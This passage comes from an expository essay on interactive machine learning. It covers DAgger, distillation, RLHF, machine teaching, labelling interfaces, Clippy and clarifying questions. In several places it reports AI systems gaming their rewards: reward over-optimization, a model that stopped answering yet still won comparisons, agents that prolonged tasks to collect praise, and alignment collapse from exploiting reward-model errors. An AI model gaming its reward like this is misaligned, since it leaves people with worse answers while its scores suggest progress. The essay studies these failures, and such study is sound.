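DAgger nevertheless outperformed earlier methods in practice. Ross and colleagues tested it on steering a car in the racing game Super Tux Kart, with a person as the expert, and on Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program that played almost perfectly.

### Language models that imitate other language models

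A language model also acts in sequence, because each word it writes becomes part of the text it continues. Developers often use distillation, which trains a small model (the student) to imitate a larger one (the teacher). A student that learns only from the teacher's finished texts has the same problem as the driver. A good teacher rarely makes an arithmetic mistake in the third line of a solution, so the student gets little practice at noticing one and recovering.

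In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its own probabilities for the next word at every point. Training then reduces the gap between the two sets of probabilities. One measure of the gap is the forward KL divergence:

Σ p(word) × ln(p(word) / q(word))

where p is the teacher's probability and q is the student's. Suppose the student has just made a slip, and the teacher gives "wait" a probability of 0.9 and "so" a probability of 0.1, while the student gives each 0.5. The divergence is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2 = 0.37, and training reduces it mainly by making "wait" more likely.

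*Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) shows that this version matches the learning step in DAgger if the developer also keeps the data from earlier rounds. The teacher serves as the expert, but it gives a probability for every possible word, while DAgger's expert names a single action. Variants that measure the gap differently or discard old data differ from DAgger in those respects.

The equivalence applies to the training objective and doesn't guarantee a good result. The teacher must also be able to recover from mistakes in a text that it would never have written, just as the driving expert must be able to get back onto the road.

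*Branching On-Policy Distillation* (2026) and *UOPD* (2026) both cite DAgger. The first also cites a 2025 paper by Niklas Lauffer and colleagues that uses expert corrections to train language-model agents over several turns, and the second also cites a later version of DAgger designed for human experts.

### Comparing the current model's answers

Preference data can go out of date in a similar way. A reward model learns from people's comparisons of a language model's answers, but training then changes the answers the language model gives. Ouyang and colleagues noted that developers could keep repeating the last two steps of InstructGPT's training, with new comparisons of the best current model's answers, but most of their own comparisons used answers from versions that had not yet been through reinforcement learning. Christiano and colleagues had already seen agents fail when all the comparisons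 were collected at the start of training.

DPO can be online or offline. Oh and colleagues used online DPO, which collects new answers from the model throughout training. Offline DPO uses a fixed set of comparisons, often between answers that other models wrote.

Online training follows the reasoning behind DAgger, but DAgger's guarantee doesn't apply to it. DAgger's expert supplies the right action, whereas a judge only picks the better of two answers, and both may be poor. If a weak model learns only from comparisons of its own answers, the judge may rarely have a good one to choose.

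That may be why offline data sometimes works well, as it did for Melikidze and colleagues, who used answers from some models much stronger than the one they were training. Their experiments don't show whether adding the trained model's own answers would have helped further.

### When the reward model stays the same

If the reward model stays fixed while the language model changes, the reward model's scores can keep rising as the answers get worse. Researchers call this over-optimization. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured it in 2022, using a large reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on the large model's labels, then tuned language models to score well on the smaller models. The scores from the smaller models kept rising, while those from the large model rose at first and then fell.

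The CueFlik user who tried to push up the reliability graph had made a similar mistake. Some later language models have gone wrong in more extreme ways, such as the one in Oh's study that stopped answering but still won most of its comparisons.

Oh's model was training on fresh answers at the time, so fresh answers are evidently not enough. The judge also has to assess them correctly, and the model's judge stayed the same throughout. DAgger avoids this problem by assuming that the expert is right in every situation the learner reaches.

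### When the model shapes its own reward model

Many developers now periodically retrain the reward model on new comparisons of the current model's answers, a procedure called iterative RLHF. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (May 2026), Gauthier, Bach and Jordan argued that this can also go wrong, because the language model's answers determine what the reward model learns next, much as a recommender system's choices affect the clicks it later learns from.

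Suppose the reward model overrates a certain kind of bad answer. The language model then produces more answers of that kind, so they make up more of the next training set. A reward model with too few parameters to describe people's tastes fully may fit those answers at the expense of others, including the ones people would like best. Gauthier and colleagues call this alignment collapse, in which the language model exploits the reward model's errors and retraining reinforces them.

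They trace the problem to short-sightedness. Standard training treats the reward model as fixed. A language model that took the next retraining into account would maximize

effective reward = current score + g · I

I is the change that adding one more copy of this answer to the training data would make to the reward model's parameters. g is the direction of parameter change that would most increase the average score of the language model's answers. Their dot product, g · I, estimates how much the extra copy would raise or lower future scores.

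The exact calculation is impractical for large models, so they simplify it by considering only how training on an answer would change that answer's own score. If people's ratings were available as numbers, the added term would be

−(score − people's rating) × ‖∇score‖²

The last factor measures how easily retraining can move the score. If the reward model scores an answer 8, people would score it 3, and the last factor is 0.1, the term is −0.5. An answer that the reward model underrates gets a bonus instead.

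A developer doesn't normally know what people would say about every answer, so a second version uses the reward model's last update. If an answer's score fell from 8 to 7.4, the program subtracts a multiple of that 0.6 drop, on the assumption that the score is still too high.

Looking ahead led Knox and Stone's agents to collect praise forever. Here it is supposed to prevent problems, but it may still be risky because the exact formula rewards any answer that raises future scores, whether or not the reward model becomes more accurate. The simplified version is safer in this respect because it penalizes answers that the reward model overrates.

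Gauthier and colleagues show the collapse most clearly in a small simulation with a known ideal answer. Standard training first moved towards that answer and then away from it, while training with the correction reached it. The correction used the true ratings, which a developer would not have. Collapse was most likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true ratings, and a larger reward model often improved standard training substantially.

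They also tuned a language model with 1 billion parameters. In each of 500 rounds, it wrote eight answers to a prompt and trained on the one with the highest score, with or without a correction. Another language model supplied the preferences, and a third judged the finished models on 817 questions.

| Correction | Wins against standard training | Losses | Ties | Share of decided comparisons won |
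|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the true preferences | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Uses the reward model's last update | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

The first correction used the source of the preferences to choose among the eight answers, so some of its advantage may come from having more information. The second is realistic, but its advantage is small. Both results show that the corrected models did better, but not that standard training had collapsed. The researchers also trained only the last part of the reward model, which limits what it can learn and may make the problem worse than it would be in a large system.

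### What happened to the correction loop

Distillation and preference fine-tuning both kept the earlier practice of collecting fresh data from the learner. Citations trace the practice directly to DAgger in distillation, and to Christiano's group in preference fine-tuning, where the group's own experiments gave a good reason for it. The expert is now often another model, which can comment on every word of thousands of texts, a task that would tire a person.

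In Crayons and CueFlik, the person who made a correction could also see its effect and undo it. Current training has mostly dropped this feature. If a preference for thorough answers had made InstructGPT long-winded, for example, its labellers would have had no way to find out or to withdraw the rankings responsible.

Crayons learned from a new stroke within three seconds. Tuning a large language model takes far longer, and one comparison among tens of thousands has little visible effect. Many labellers also share one model, so giving each of them an undo button would make little sense.

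Developers can still undo training by returning to a copy of the model saved earlier in the process. But this reverses everything the model learned after that point, whereas a CueFlik user could remove a single bad example.

It is unclear how much language models lose by this, because CueFlik's undo function helped people teaching a simple visual idea for a few minutes, and Gauthier's experiments had no human labellers. A direct test would have a small group of labellers tune a small model. Some of them would see how its answers changed after each batch of comparisons and be able to withdraw a batch.

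## Teaching a concept the teacher is still working out

People who correct a learner may still be deciding what they want it to learn. Someone sorting web pages about gardening might accept a page about botanical gardens on Monday and reject a similar one on Thursday. The mathematical theory of teaching leaves out this difficulty because it assumes the teacher already knows the concept.

### The ideal teacher

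In *Machine Teaching* (2015), Zhu defined the subject as finding the best training set for a given learning algorithm and target model. A pathologist who already knew the cut-off for the blood samples could teach it with two of them, one just below it and one just above, whereas the program needed ten when it chose for itself. Two examples are enough however precise the cut-off has to be, because the teacher can always pick a pair that lie closer together (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, 2018).

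In one version of the problem, the teacher looks for the training set D that minimizes

‖θ̂ − θ\*‖² + η × (number of examples in D)

Here θ\* is the target, θ̂ is the model the learner would build from D, and η is the penalty for each extra example. To solve this, the teacher has to predict which model the learner would build from every possible training set.

Suppose a teacher wants a program to learn that apples cost £2 a kilo. If the program simply fits the data, one example is enough: 1 kilo for £2. But many programs also pull their estimates towards zero to avoid overreacting to small samples. One common method, ridge regression, picks the price θ that minimizes

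(y − θx)² + λθ²

for an example in which x kilos cost y pounds. With λ = 0.5, the true example produces an estimate of 2/1.5 = £1.33. To get the program to £2, the teacher has to give a false example, 1 kilo for £3, because 3/1.5 = 2. The same false example would teach the first program that apples cost £3.

A teacher who is wrong about the learner can do worse than one who just tells the truth. In *Interactive Optimal Teaching with Unknown Learners*, Melo, Guerra and Lopes found that teaching suffered significantly from such mistakes, even when the learner was very simple.

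Zhu and colleagues explain why someone who already knows the target would need to teach it. A geologist can't copy her knowledge of rock types into her students' heads, so she picks rocks to show them. An attacker who wants a spam filter to let certain messages through can send it emails designed to shift its threshold. The theory also covers teachers who can recognize every correct output but can't write down the rule, as long as their judgment stays the same throughout.

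### A language for teachers

Simard, Amershi and colleagues used the same name in *Machine Teaching* (2017) for a more practical programme at Microsoft, which aimed to make model builders more productive. In the typical product team they describe, the person with the problem wrote labelling guidelines and sent out perhaps 50,000 examples for labelling. On reading the results, that person might find that the guidelines were wrong and have to start again. One pass through the whole process, including engineering and tests, usually took weeks.

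Simard and colleagues wanted a single person who knew the subject to be able to do the whole job, without knowing how the algorithm worked. That person would need to express more than labels:

| Kind of knowledge | Example |
|---|---|
| Selection | Searching for "source of proteins" and finding recipes that use insects |
| Label | Marking a page as a recipe, not a recipe, or undecided |
| Schema | Stating that anything about tennis is also about sport |
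| Feature | Supplying a list of car brands to help recognize pages about cars |
| Decomposition | Building a classifier for bonsai pages and using it inside one for gardening |

The teacher keeps searching for examples that the model gets wrong and adds them to the training set. If the model can no longer fit the whole set, the teacher looks for the reason. A label may be wrong, or the model may have no feature that separates two pages a person can easily tell apart. If the feature is missing, the teacher adds it.

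Simard and colleagues saw little use for uncertainty sampling here. A model that has never been trained on an insect recipe won't necessarily be uncertain about pages that contain one, but a person can think of insect recipes and search for them. People also know that "recipe" is a better clue than "the", even if "the" works better on the training set by chance.

For *Interactive machine teaching*, Ramos, Meek and colleagues later built a teaching program along these lines and watched people without machine learning expertise use it. *Human-AI Interaction Design in Machine Teaching* (2022) divides the teacher's work in that study into planning a curriculum and explaining the subject. The teachers selected examples, reviewed and corrected predictions, and built features and schemas.

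The 2017 paper by Simard and colleagues is mainly an argument. They mention successful uses inside Microsoft but report no comparison with ordinary labelling. They also exclude problems with plentiful labelled data, such as speech recognition, where they expect a powerful algorithm to do well without a teacher.

### What people want to tell a learner

There is better evidence that people want to give more than labels. *Power to the People* (2014), by Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, describes a 2007 experiment in which Simone Stumpf and colleagues showed people paper mock-ups of an email sorter that explained its predictions. The researchers asked for any feedback that might correct its mistakes and collected about 500 pieces. People suggested new features, changed the importance of existing ones, and corrected how the program extracted information from the text.

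Ramos, Ng and colleagues (2020), in *Do Machine Teachers Dream of Algorithms?*, asked 20 people to teach an imaginary learner, played by the researchers, to recognize documents about food or business. Participants could mark up the documents and write notes and tags. They formed theories about how the learner worked, even though the researchers had told them not to worry about it. Many gave rules, such as looking for food words in the title first. Some marked evidence as strong or weak, and one wanted a certain set of words to make the learner "90% sure".

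Some of these theories would have misled a real learner. Many people offered only clues that belonged to a single label, and some left out "money" because it was too general, although a program that adds up weak evidence could have used it. Unlike Zhu's ideal teacher, who knows exactly how the learner works, these teachers guessed, and they mostly guessed that it followed rules.

People also want to give more than praise and blame. Amershi and colleagues report a 2011 study in which people taught a simulated drone by demonstration, by feedback or by giving examples of a concept. Nobody used feedback alone, and most gave it after teaching in some other way. Another 2011 study let users of a film website respond to a recommendation with "like this, but less violent". 89% of participants liked the feature and 79% wanted it to stay, though this doesn't show that it led them to better films.

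All this shows what people will say when someone invites them to say it. Whether a program can use it is a separate matter.

### Asking a classifier why

In 2011, Todd Kulesza and colleagues tested a working text classifier that let people ask why it had put a message in one folder instead of another. It showed a bar chart of the words responsible. If the chart linked "job" more strongly with news than with résumés, for example, a person could drag the bars to reverse that. Researchers call this exchange explanatory debugging, in which the program explains its prediction and the person corrects the explanation.

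According to Amershi and colleagues, most participants significantly improved their classifiers this way, but all of them ran into difficulties. They had trouble choosing which of several thousand words to adjust, and they couldn't understand why changing one word altered the predictions for seemingly unrelated messages.

The second difficulty arose because the program used a naive Bayes classifier, which multiplies together the evidence from separate words. If it counts "job" as evidence for news at 2 to 1, and a person changes this to 4 to 1 for résumés, the odds shift toward résumés by a factor of 8 for every message that contains the word. A news report that the program had correctly filed at odds of 5 to 1 for news now has odds of 5 to 8, so the program moves it to the résumés.

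The person was right about the word but still made the program worse at sorting that report. A label also affects how the program sorts other messages, but the person only has to be right about the message they are labeling.

### Changing the definition while labelling

People can change what they mean by a category as they label examples of it. Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014) named this *concept evolution* in *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*.

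*Better Machine Learning Through Data* (Amershi, 2016) summarizes a test in which nine machine learning experts labelled the same 200 web pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, each expert gave the same label 81.7% of the time and changed about 37 labels.

For six of the nine experts, those changes ran mostly from yes to no or mostly from no to yes, by more than chance would explain. Those six had probably become stricter or more lenient about what counted. Carelessness could explain some of the changes, but it should produce about as many in each direction.

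Structured labelling lets people put off deciding exactly what a concept includes. Someone labelling pictures of cats can make a group called "lions" and another called "cat posters", and place each under "cat" or "not cat" for now. If they later decide that lions don't count, they can move the whole group at once. An assisted version also recommended groups and showed similar items.

Amershi reports that people revised their labels more with this tool, labelled more consistently, and preferred it to ordinary labelling. The differences were statistically significant, but she gives no figures for their size. More revision is a good sign because people who had changed their minds could apply the new definition to earlier examples.

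Simard and colleagues recommended the same approach for the gardening pages. Labelling botanical gardens separately lets the teacher include or exclude those pages later without rereading every page. They admitted that the separate label does nothing for the learning algorithm.

### Settling for what the learner can do

People sometimes also change their goal when they see what the learner does well. Rebecca Fiebrink and colleagues' Wekinator let musicians design instruments they played by moving in front of a camera. A musician paired some gestures with sounds, and a neural network computed the sounds for the gestures in between. Amershi and colleagues report that students who used it learned to give clearer examples, and that some adjusted their goals to match what the program could do. A professional cellist training it to recognize her bowing discovered that she bowed less precisely than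 she had thought.

Adjusting to the learner is harmless in music, where the player is the judge and can be happy with an instrument they didn't plan. It would be less welcome in someone hired to check whether answers are true. If a labeller gets used to a model's vague answers and starts to accept them, the developer may mistake the higher ratings for progress.

### Criteria drift

The problem came up again when developers began to use language models as judges. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shreya Shankar and colleagues watched nine practitioners use EvalGen, a program that helps people write criteria for a model's outputs and then checks automatic graders against their own grades. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they also discovered their criteria by grading. Shankar and colleagues called this *criteria drift*.

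Suppose a developer is grading summaries of customer complaints and has written a rule that they must be short. The tenth summary is short but leaves out the refund the customer asked for, so the developer adds a rule that summaries must include the customer's request. The first nine grades were based on the old standard, while grades from the tenth onward use the new one. An automatic grader that matched all ten would have to apply both standards.

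Shankar's group also found that some criteria depended on the particular outputs people had seen. This goes a little further than concept evolution. The cat pictures stay the same while a person labels them, but a language model's outputs change with every new version. A rubric based on one model's mistakes may not cover the next model's.

The study had nine participants, so it can show that criteria drift happens but not how often. It still casts doubt on any procedure in which developers settle the criteria before they look at the outputs.

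### Instructions in words

Much of current practice begins with written criteria. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model criticizes and revises its own answers according to written principles, then uses such principles to compare pairs of answers. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, sets out how its models should behave and which instructions take priority. Judge models also work from written rubrics.

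These documents let people express much of what Stumpf's and Ramos's participants wanted to express. A person can state a rule, say that one consideration matters more than another, or describe an exception. Earlier learning systems needed someone to translate such statements into features and weights, but a pretrained language model can use them directly.

Written criteria also make it easier to change one's mind. If the developer in the example above adds the rule about refunds, a judge model can regrade the old summaries under the new rubric. This serves the same purpose as moving the lions, as long as the developer rereads some of the results.

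The difficulties that Kulesza's participants had may remain, though. A developer who changes one sentence of a long document has no bar chart showing which answers will change, and some of those answers may be on unrelated subjects.

Guidelines for human labellers are harder to revise, because people have already spent time applying them. *Revolt* (2017), a study of paid online labelling, found that complete guidelines are often too much work to write, even for simple concepts. When guidelines are incomplete, labellers fill the gaps in different ways. Screening out careless workers doesn't prevent this, because even careful workers can interpret an unclear rule differently.

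Ouyang and colleagues report that they also changed InstructGPT's labelling instructions as they came to understand what they were trying to measure. They told labellers to put helpfulness first while collecting training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

A ranking made before the instructions changed shows that answer A beat answer B, but not whether it would still win under the later instructions. InstructGPT's labellers also recorded some details about each answer, such as whether it was harmful, so the developers could have found some of the affected rankings, which they couldn't have done from the choices alone.

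The labeller is often not the person whose concept is changing. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that project managers and clients often decide which values annotators should apply. A labeller who notices that a definition doesn't work may not have the authority to change it, and the person who does may read only a few of the answers.

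### Breaking answers into claims

A different way to help labellers is to make the answers easier to compare. In *DxHF*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) built an interface that uses GPT-4 to split two long answers into short claims, each containing one piece of information. The interface shows the claims most relevant to the question in darker text and draws lines between similar claims in the two answers. Labellers can still read the original answers.

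In the main test, 160 people each compared five pairs of answers with this interface and five with an ordinary one. Shi and colleagues counted a choice as correct if it matched the label in a public Anthropic dataset of human preferences.

| | Ordinary interface | DxHF |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that matched the dataset | 61.6% | 66.3% |
| Average time per comparison | | 18 seconds longer |

Among the 138 people who were not fully certain of their choices, the gain was 6.4 percentage points. A test with 36 people suggested that both the shading and the lines helped, but accuracy differed by only a few points.

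A gain of 4.7 points may look small, but it compares well with the usual alternative of asking more people. If three people each match the dataset 61.6% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority will match it

0.616³ + 3 × 0.616² × 0.384 = 0.67

of the time, about as often as one person with DxHF. The two extra opinions would take at least 20 seconds, because the researchers excluded anyone who spent less than 10 seconds on a response. Real labellers also tend to make some of the same mistakes, which would make the majority less accurate than this.

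Even with DxHF, people disagreed with the dataset on a third of the pairs, compared with the half expected from guessing. Measuring accuracy by agreement with the dataset has a weakness, because some of those disagreements may be reasonable differences about what is helpful. An interface that removes them doesn't necessarily make people more accurate. The shading could also steer everyone towards the same claims.

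Shi and colleagues say the method doesn't suit judgments of tone, style or coherence, which apply to a whole answer. One participant warned that people might analyse the claims without ever reading the full text.

Unlike Simard's decomposition, which breaks up the concept, DxHF breaks up the answers. A labeller who prefers A because of its third claim still submits only "A", so the reward model never receives the reason the interface helped them find.

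### Links between the newer and older work

Shi and colleagues cite Shankar's paper and a 2024 paper on machine teaching, but none of the work by Zhu, Simard, Stumpf or Kulesza. They take the idea of decomposition from 1975 research on human judgment. They write that they know of no earlier studies on improving feedback for language models beyond simple comparison. With DxHF, they therefore seem to have rediscovered the older idea of helping labellers through the interface.

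Criteria drift closely resembles concept evolution, but Shankar's group may have either discovered it independently or carried the idea over from the earlier work. Both papers appeared at human-computer interaction conferences, whose researchers often know each other's work.

Structured labelling, which lets people group doubtful cases and settle them later, seems to have disappeared from preference collection. Shi and colleagues describe interfaces that ask people to choose, rate or rank answers, but mention none that allow this grouping. It is too early to say that this lesson has been dropped, because Shankar studied people who were writing their own criteria, not labellers who were following someone else's. Giving preference labellers the same pairs again after four weeks would show whether their standards shift in one direction, as the standards of Kulesza's experts did.

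Pretrained models have largely replaced the features and word weights that earlier teachers had to supply. Zhu's minimal training sets have never had much use in preference fine-tuning, because they require a finished target concept and developers are still revising theirs.

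## Deciding when the system should act, ask or wait

When a request is unclear, a system can guess what the person wants, ask, or wait until it knows more. Wrong guesses and needless questions both waste the person's time. In the 1990s, researchers at Microsoft worked out a way to weigh these risks, but the company's best-known assistant, Clippy, made little use of it.

### From a geography tutor to an email assistant

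Early teaching programs showed students fixed text and questions that a teacher had entered, along with the expected answers. In *AI in CAI*, Carbonell (1970) described SCHOLAR, a more flexible program that stored facts about geography as a network. SCHOLAR used the network both to generate questions and to answer the student's questions, so either side could take the lead. Carbonell called this a mixed-initiative dialogue.

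Unlike students working with a tutor, people reading their email don't expect to be asked questions. Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), set out twelve principles for programs that offer help while someone is busy with something else. For example, such a program should take into account how much an interruption would bother the user, and should be easy to start and stop.

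Eric Horvitz's test case was LookOut, an addition to Microsoft Outlook that looked for emails about meetings and could open the calendar or draft an appointment. A text classifier estimated the probability that the user wanted this help. Its first training set had about 500 messages that called for the calendar and 500 that didn't.

### The threshold for acting

To decide whether to act on such an estimate, Horvitz gives each possible outcome a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the values are as follows:

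| | User wants the calendar | User doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| LookOut opens it | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| LookOut waits | 0.4 | 1.0 |

If p is the probability that the user wants the calendar, the expected values are

- opening it: 1.0p + 0.6(1 − p)
- waiting: 0.4p + 1.0(1 − p)

The threshold p\* is the probability at which the two are equal. Compared with waiting, opening the calendar gains B = 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6 if the user wants it and loses C = 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4 if not. The gain and the loss balance when p\*B = (1 − p\*)C, so

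p\* = C / (B + C) = 0.4 / (0.6 + 0.4) = 0.4

LookOut should therefore open the calendar at any probability above 0.4, even if the user is slightly more likely not to want it.

The threshold changes with the situation. An unwanted window does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else. If the value of an unwanted window drops from 0.6 to 0.1, C rises to 0.9 and p\* to 0.6. Having to open the calendar by hand is worse than usual for a user in a hurry. If the value of waiting when the user wants the calendar drops from 0.4 to 0, with C back at 0.4, B rises to 1.0 and p\* falls to 0.29.

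### Asking as a third option

LookOut could also ask whether the user wanted the calendar. A question is less disruptive than an unwanted window, but slower than simply opening the calendar for someone who wants it. Suppose asking is worth 0.8 if the user wants the calendar and 0.9 if not. Comparing the options in pairs gives two thresholds:

- Asking is better than waiting when p is above 0.1 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.2.
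- Acting is better than asking when p is above 0.3 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6.

LookOut should wait when the probability is below 0.2, ask when it is between 0.2 and 0.6, and act when it is above 0.6. At 0.4, acting and waiting are each worth 0.76, and asking is worth 0.86.

If people found questions more annoying, and the two values of asking fell to 0.6 and 0.7, its expected value at that point would be 0.66. LookOut should then never ask, because if asking is no better than the two alternatives where they are tied, it is no better than the best alternative at any other point.

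LookOut came with default values, but users could change them or set the two thresholds directly. If the user didn't answer a question, it made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. When it couldn't work out the date of a meeting, it showed a whole week instead of guessing a day. Horvitz also found that people spent more time on long messages before they wanted the calendar, so LookOut waited longer to offer help when a message was longer.

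### What Lumière did and what Microsoft shipped

Horvitz's principles came after several years of work on help for Microsoft Office. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes an early study in which people did tasks in Excel while an experimental help system seemed to watch and advise them. The advice really came from experts in another room, who could see the screen but didn't know what the tasks were.

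The experts were usually unsure what a person was trying to do. Their bad advice caused problems because people took it seriously and began trying out the features it mentioned. The experts then thought they had guessed correctly and sent more of the same advice. With practice, they became more cautious and began their advice with phrases such as "if you are trying to do x".

The team then built a prototype for Excel that used people's actions to estimate whether they wanted help. Suppose people want help at one moment in ten, which is odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that a long pause is three times as common when they want help as when they don't, and that searching through several menus is four times as common. If the two signs are independent, seeing both multiplies the odds by 12, giving 12 to 9, or a probability of 57%.

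The prototype offered help when this probability passed a threshold, which the user set with a slider running from "bother me less" to "bother me more". Horvitz's *Lumiere Project* calls this a "volume control" for interruptions. The help appeared in a small window that let the user keep working. If the user ignored it, the window displayed an apology and closed, and the offer did not return until the program's best estimate had changed.

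Microsoft based the Office Assistant on this work and released it with Office 97. Its default character was an animated paper clip, soon known as Clippy. According to Horvitz and colleagues, the product left out much of the prototype:

| | Excel prototype | Office Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | about 40 problems in Excel | up to thousands of goals in each program |
| Evidence from actions | combinations of actions over time | a few simple, recent actions |
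| User's skill | remembered between sessions | ignored |
| Typed questions | combined with evidence from actions | analysed separately |
| Help based on the estimated probability | offered without a request | available only on request |

*More about learning from the past*, a blog post from the Office team, gives an example of help on request. Someone who chose Print, cancelled, and chose Print again could click the character to get suggestions about printing.

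Horvitz writes that the Office team instead used fairly simple rules to trigger the unrequested tips, and that the researchers had worried this would distract people. Salon's *Tough Room for the 'Toons* (1997), which drew on an interview with him, described the periodic tips as essentially random.

Clippy's most notorious rule applied when someone started a document, typed "Dear" and a name, and pressed return. A message then appeared saying that the person seemed to be writing a letter and offering help. Steven Sinofsky, who led the Office 97 design team, calls this "really the mistake" in the Clippy chapter of his memoir *Hardcore Software*. People who accepted the offer got a very complicated set of options, most of which they never used.

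The guess was probably right, since someone who types "Dear Anna" is almost certainly writing a letter, but most people can write one without help. In Horvitz's calculation, p should be the probability that the user wants the service, and a rule that detects letters doesn't estimate that.

Sinofsky is less confident than Horvitz that using more of the research would have saved the product. He says deciding when to step in was the hardest part, and the probabilistic approach was inadequate because Office had too many commands. The 1998 paper describes how the prototype worked but reports no test of whether its interruptions helped people. The Office Assistant is therefore good evidence against crude rules, but it doesn't show that Lumière's method would have succeeded.

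Early users quoted by Salon called the character "pesky" and "rude", although Sinofsky told the magazine that feedback had been overwhelmingly positive. The team later acknowledged in a blog post that reviewers almost universally disliked it, while some users wrote to say they loved it. Microsoft turned it off by default in Office XP (Microsoft, 2001).

### Guidelines for timing, dismissal and correction

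Twenty years after Horvitz's principles, Amershi, Weld and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, combined 168 recommendations from research, industry and the press into 18 guidelines. Horvitz was one of the authors, and eight of the guidelines correspond to his principles. Five of the 18 concern when a system should step in and what should happen if it gets this wrong:

| Guideline | What a design should do | Example from the study |
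|---|---|---|
| Time services based on context | Act or interrupt at a moment that suits the person's task | A navigation app gives directions as the driver needs them |
| Support efficient invocation | Make help easy to request | A voice assistant responds to a spoken command |
| Support efficient dismissal | Make unwanted help easy to ignore | A shop puts recommendations where people can scroll past them |
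| Support efficient correction | Make mistakes easy to fix | A voice assistant shows a new reminder with a "Tap to Edit" label |
| Scope services when in doubt | Ask, or do less, when unsure of the person's goal | A phone keyboard suggests three or four words instead of inserting one |

To test the guidelines, the team asked 49 designers, researchers and other practitioners to look for examples in 20 popular products, such as email programs and fitness trackers. After removing duplicates and misunderstandings, the team had 785 responses: 313 where a product followed a guideline, 277 where it broke one, 89 that were neutral and 106 where the guideline didn't apply. The team then reworded the unclear guidelines and had experts check the changes.

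The study found that the guidelines apply to many kinds of product and that products often break them. The participants inspected products, and nobody compared versions designed with and without the guidelines, so the study doesn't show how much users gain when a product follows them.

The timing guideline was one of the guidelines participants most often called inapplicable, because some products, such as search engines, acted only when asked. An ordinary chat model also waits for the user to write first, so it rarely has to decide whether to interrupt. But it often has to decide whether to answer a request or ask the user to clarify it.

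### Why a chat model may guess

Suppose someone asks a chat model for the best time of year to visit Cambridge. About 70% of people who ask this mean the city in England, and the rest mean the one in Massachusetts. The model can answer for England or ask which city the person means.

Suppose a user asks when to visit a city whose name could refer to a place in England or one elsewhere. Raters score the answer for the English city 1 if that is the city they had in mind and 0 if it isn't, and its average score is 0.7. They give a question asking which city the user means 0.4, because it doesn't tell them when to go. Training on these scores teaches the model to guess rather than ask.

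The result changes if people judge the whole conversation, because the model can give the right answer once the user has replied. If the extra turn lowers the score by 0.1, asking scores 0.9, which is better than guessing. In Horvitz's terms, the model should then guess only when it is more than 90% sure which city the person means. Scoring single replies lowers that threshold to 40%.

The figures are invented, and real raters may value a good question more highly. If raters already take the later conversation into account, as in Knox's reading of chat training, ratings of single replies are enough to teach a model when to ask. One way to investigate whether raters do this is to look at how trained models behave.

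### Fewer signs of checking

People in conversation continually check that they understand each other. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) measured three ways of doing this: asking what something means, asking a follow-up question, and sending a message that only acknowledges what the other person said.

The researchers took 100 conversations from each of three collections, in which one person was supporting, teaching or trying to persuade another. At each of that person's turns, they had GPT-3.5 write the next message, given the conversation so far and a short instruction, such as to play a therapist. GPT-4 then classified both the human and the GPT-3.5 messages. Its labels agreed well with the researchers' own on a test set.

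| Share of messages, people / GPT-3.5 | Clarifying question | Follow-up question | Acknowledgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 3.1% / 0% | 27.9% / 10.8% | 12.9% / 1.1% |
| Language teaching | 3.8% / 0.6% | 12.0% / 11.6% | 16.6% / 5.7% |
| Persuasion | 0.3% / 0% | 8.2% / 1.7% | 6.1% / 1.8% |

On average, the model was 77.5% less likely than people to do these things, but in language teaching it asked about as many follow-up questions as the human teachers.

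Shaikh and colleagues conclude that training on demonstrations doesn't improve this behaviour and that preference training makes it worse. On the emotional support conversations, they compared a Mistral model trained on demonstrations with one also trained with DPO, and the results support only part of that conclusion. With DPO, follow-up questions fell from 20.0% of messages to 16.0%, but acknowledgements rose from 12.1% to 19.1%. Clarifying questions rose from 0.5% to 0.9%, which could be due to chance.

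The study is therefore stronger evidence that the chat models of 2023 asked too few questions than that preference training caused this. It measured how closely the models resembled people, but did not test whether the conversations would have gone better if the models had asked more.

### Judging a question by what follows

One remedy is to judge the question only after seeing whether it helped. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024), Zhang, Knox and Choi collected "double-turn preferences" for this purpose. In the Cambridge example, the comparison would include the user's reply to the question and the model's next answer. When they evaluated the models, a simulated user supplied the replies.

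One method trains a model on comparisons that include the next part of the conversation, so the labeller doesn't have to imagine it. On question-answering tasks, this worked better than training on preferences between single replies. The method could also train a model to decide when to ask a question, instead of asking everyone.

*CollabLLM* (2025), by Shirley Wu, Michel Galley and colleagues, rewards each possible reply according to how the conversation turns out when a simulated user continues it for several more turns. The reward includes a penalty for length, so the model can't keep increasing its reward by prolonging the conversation. Knox and Stone's agents had done something similar by putting off the end of a task.

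In a test with 201 people, *CollabLLM* raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4%. The extra interaction therefore saved more time than it took, at least on the writing tasks in the test.

Both methods depend on how realistic the simulated user is. Like the oracle of active learning, a simulated user may answer every question clearly and without getting annoyed. A model trained with one could learn to ask questions that real people can't or don't want to answer. *CollabLLM*'s test with real people reduces this worry, but a company would need to repeat the test for other kinds of work.

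### Agents that can do damage

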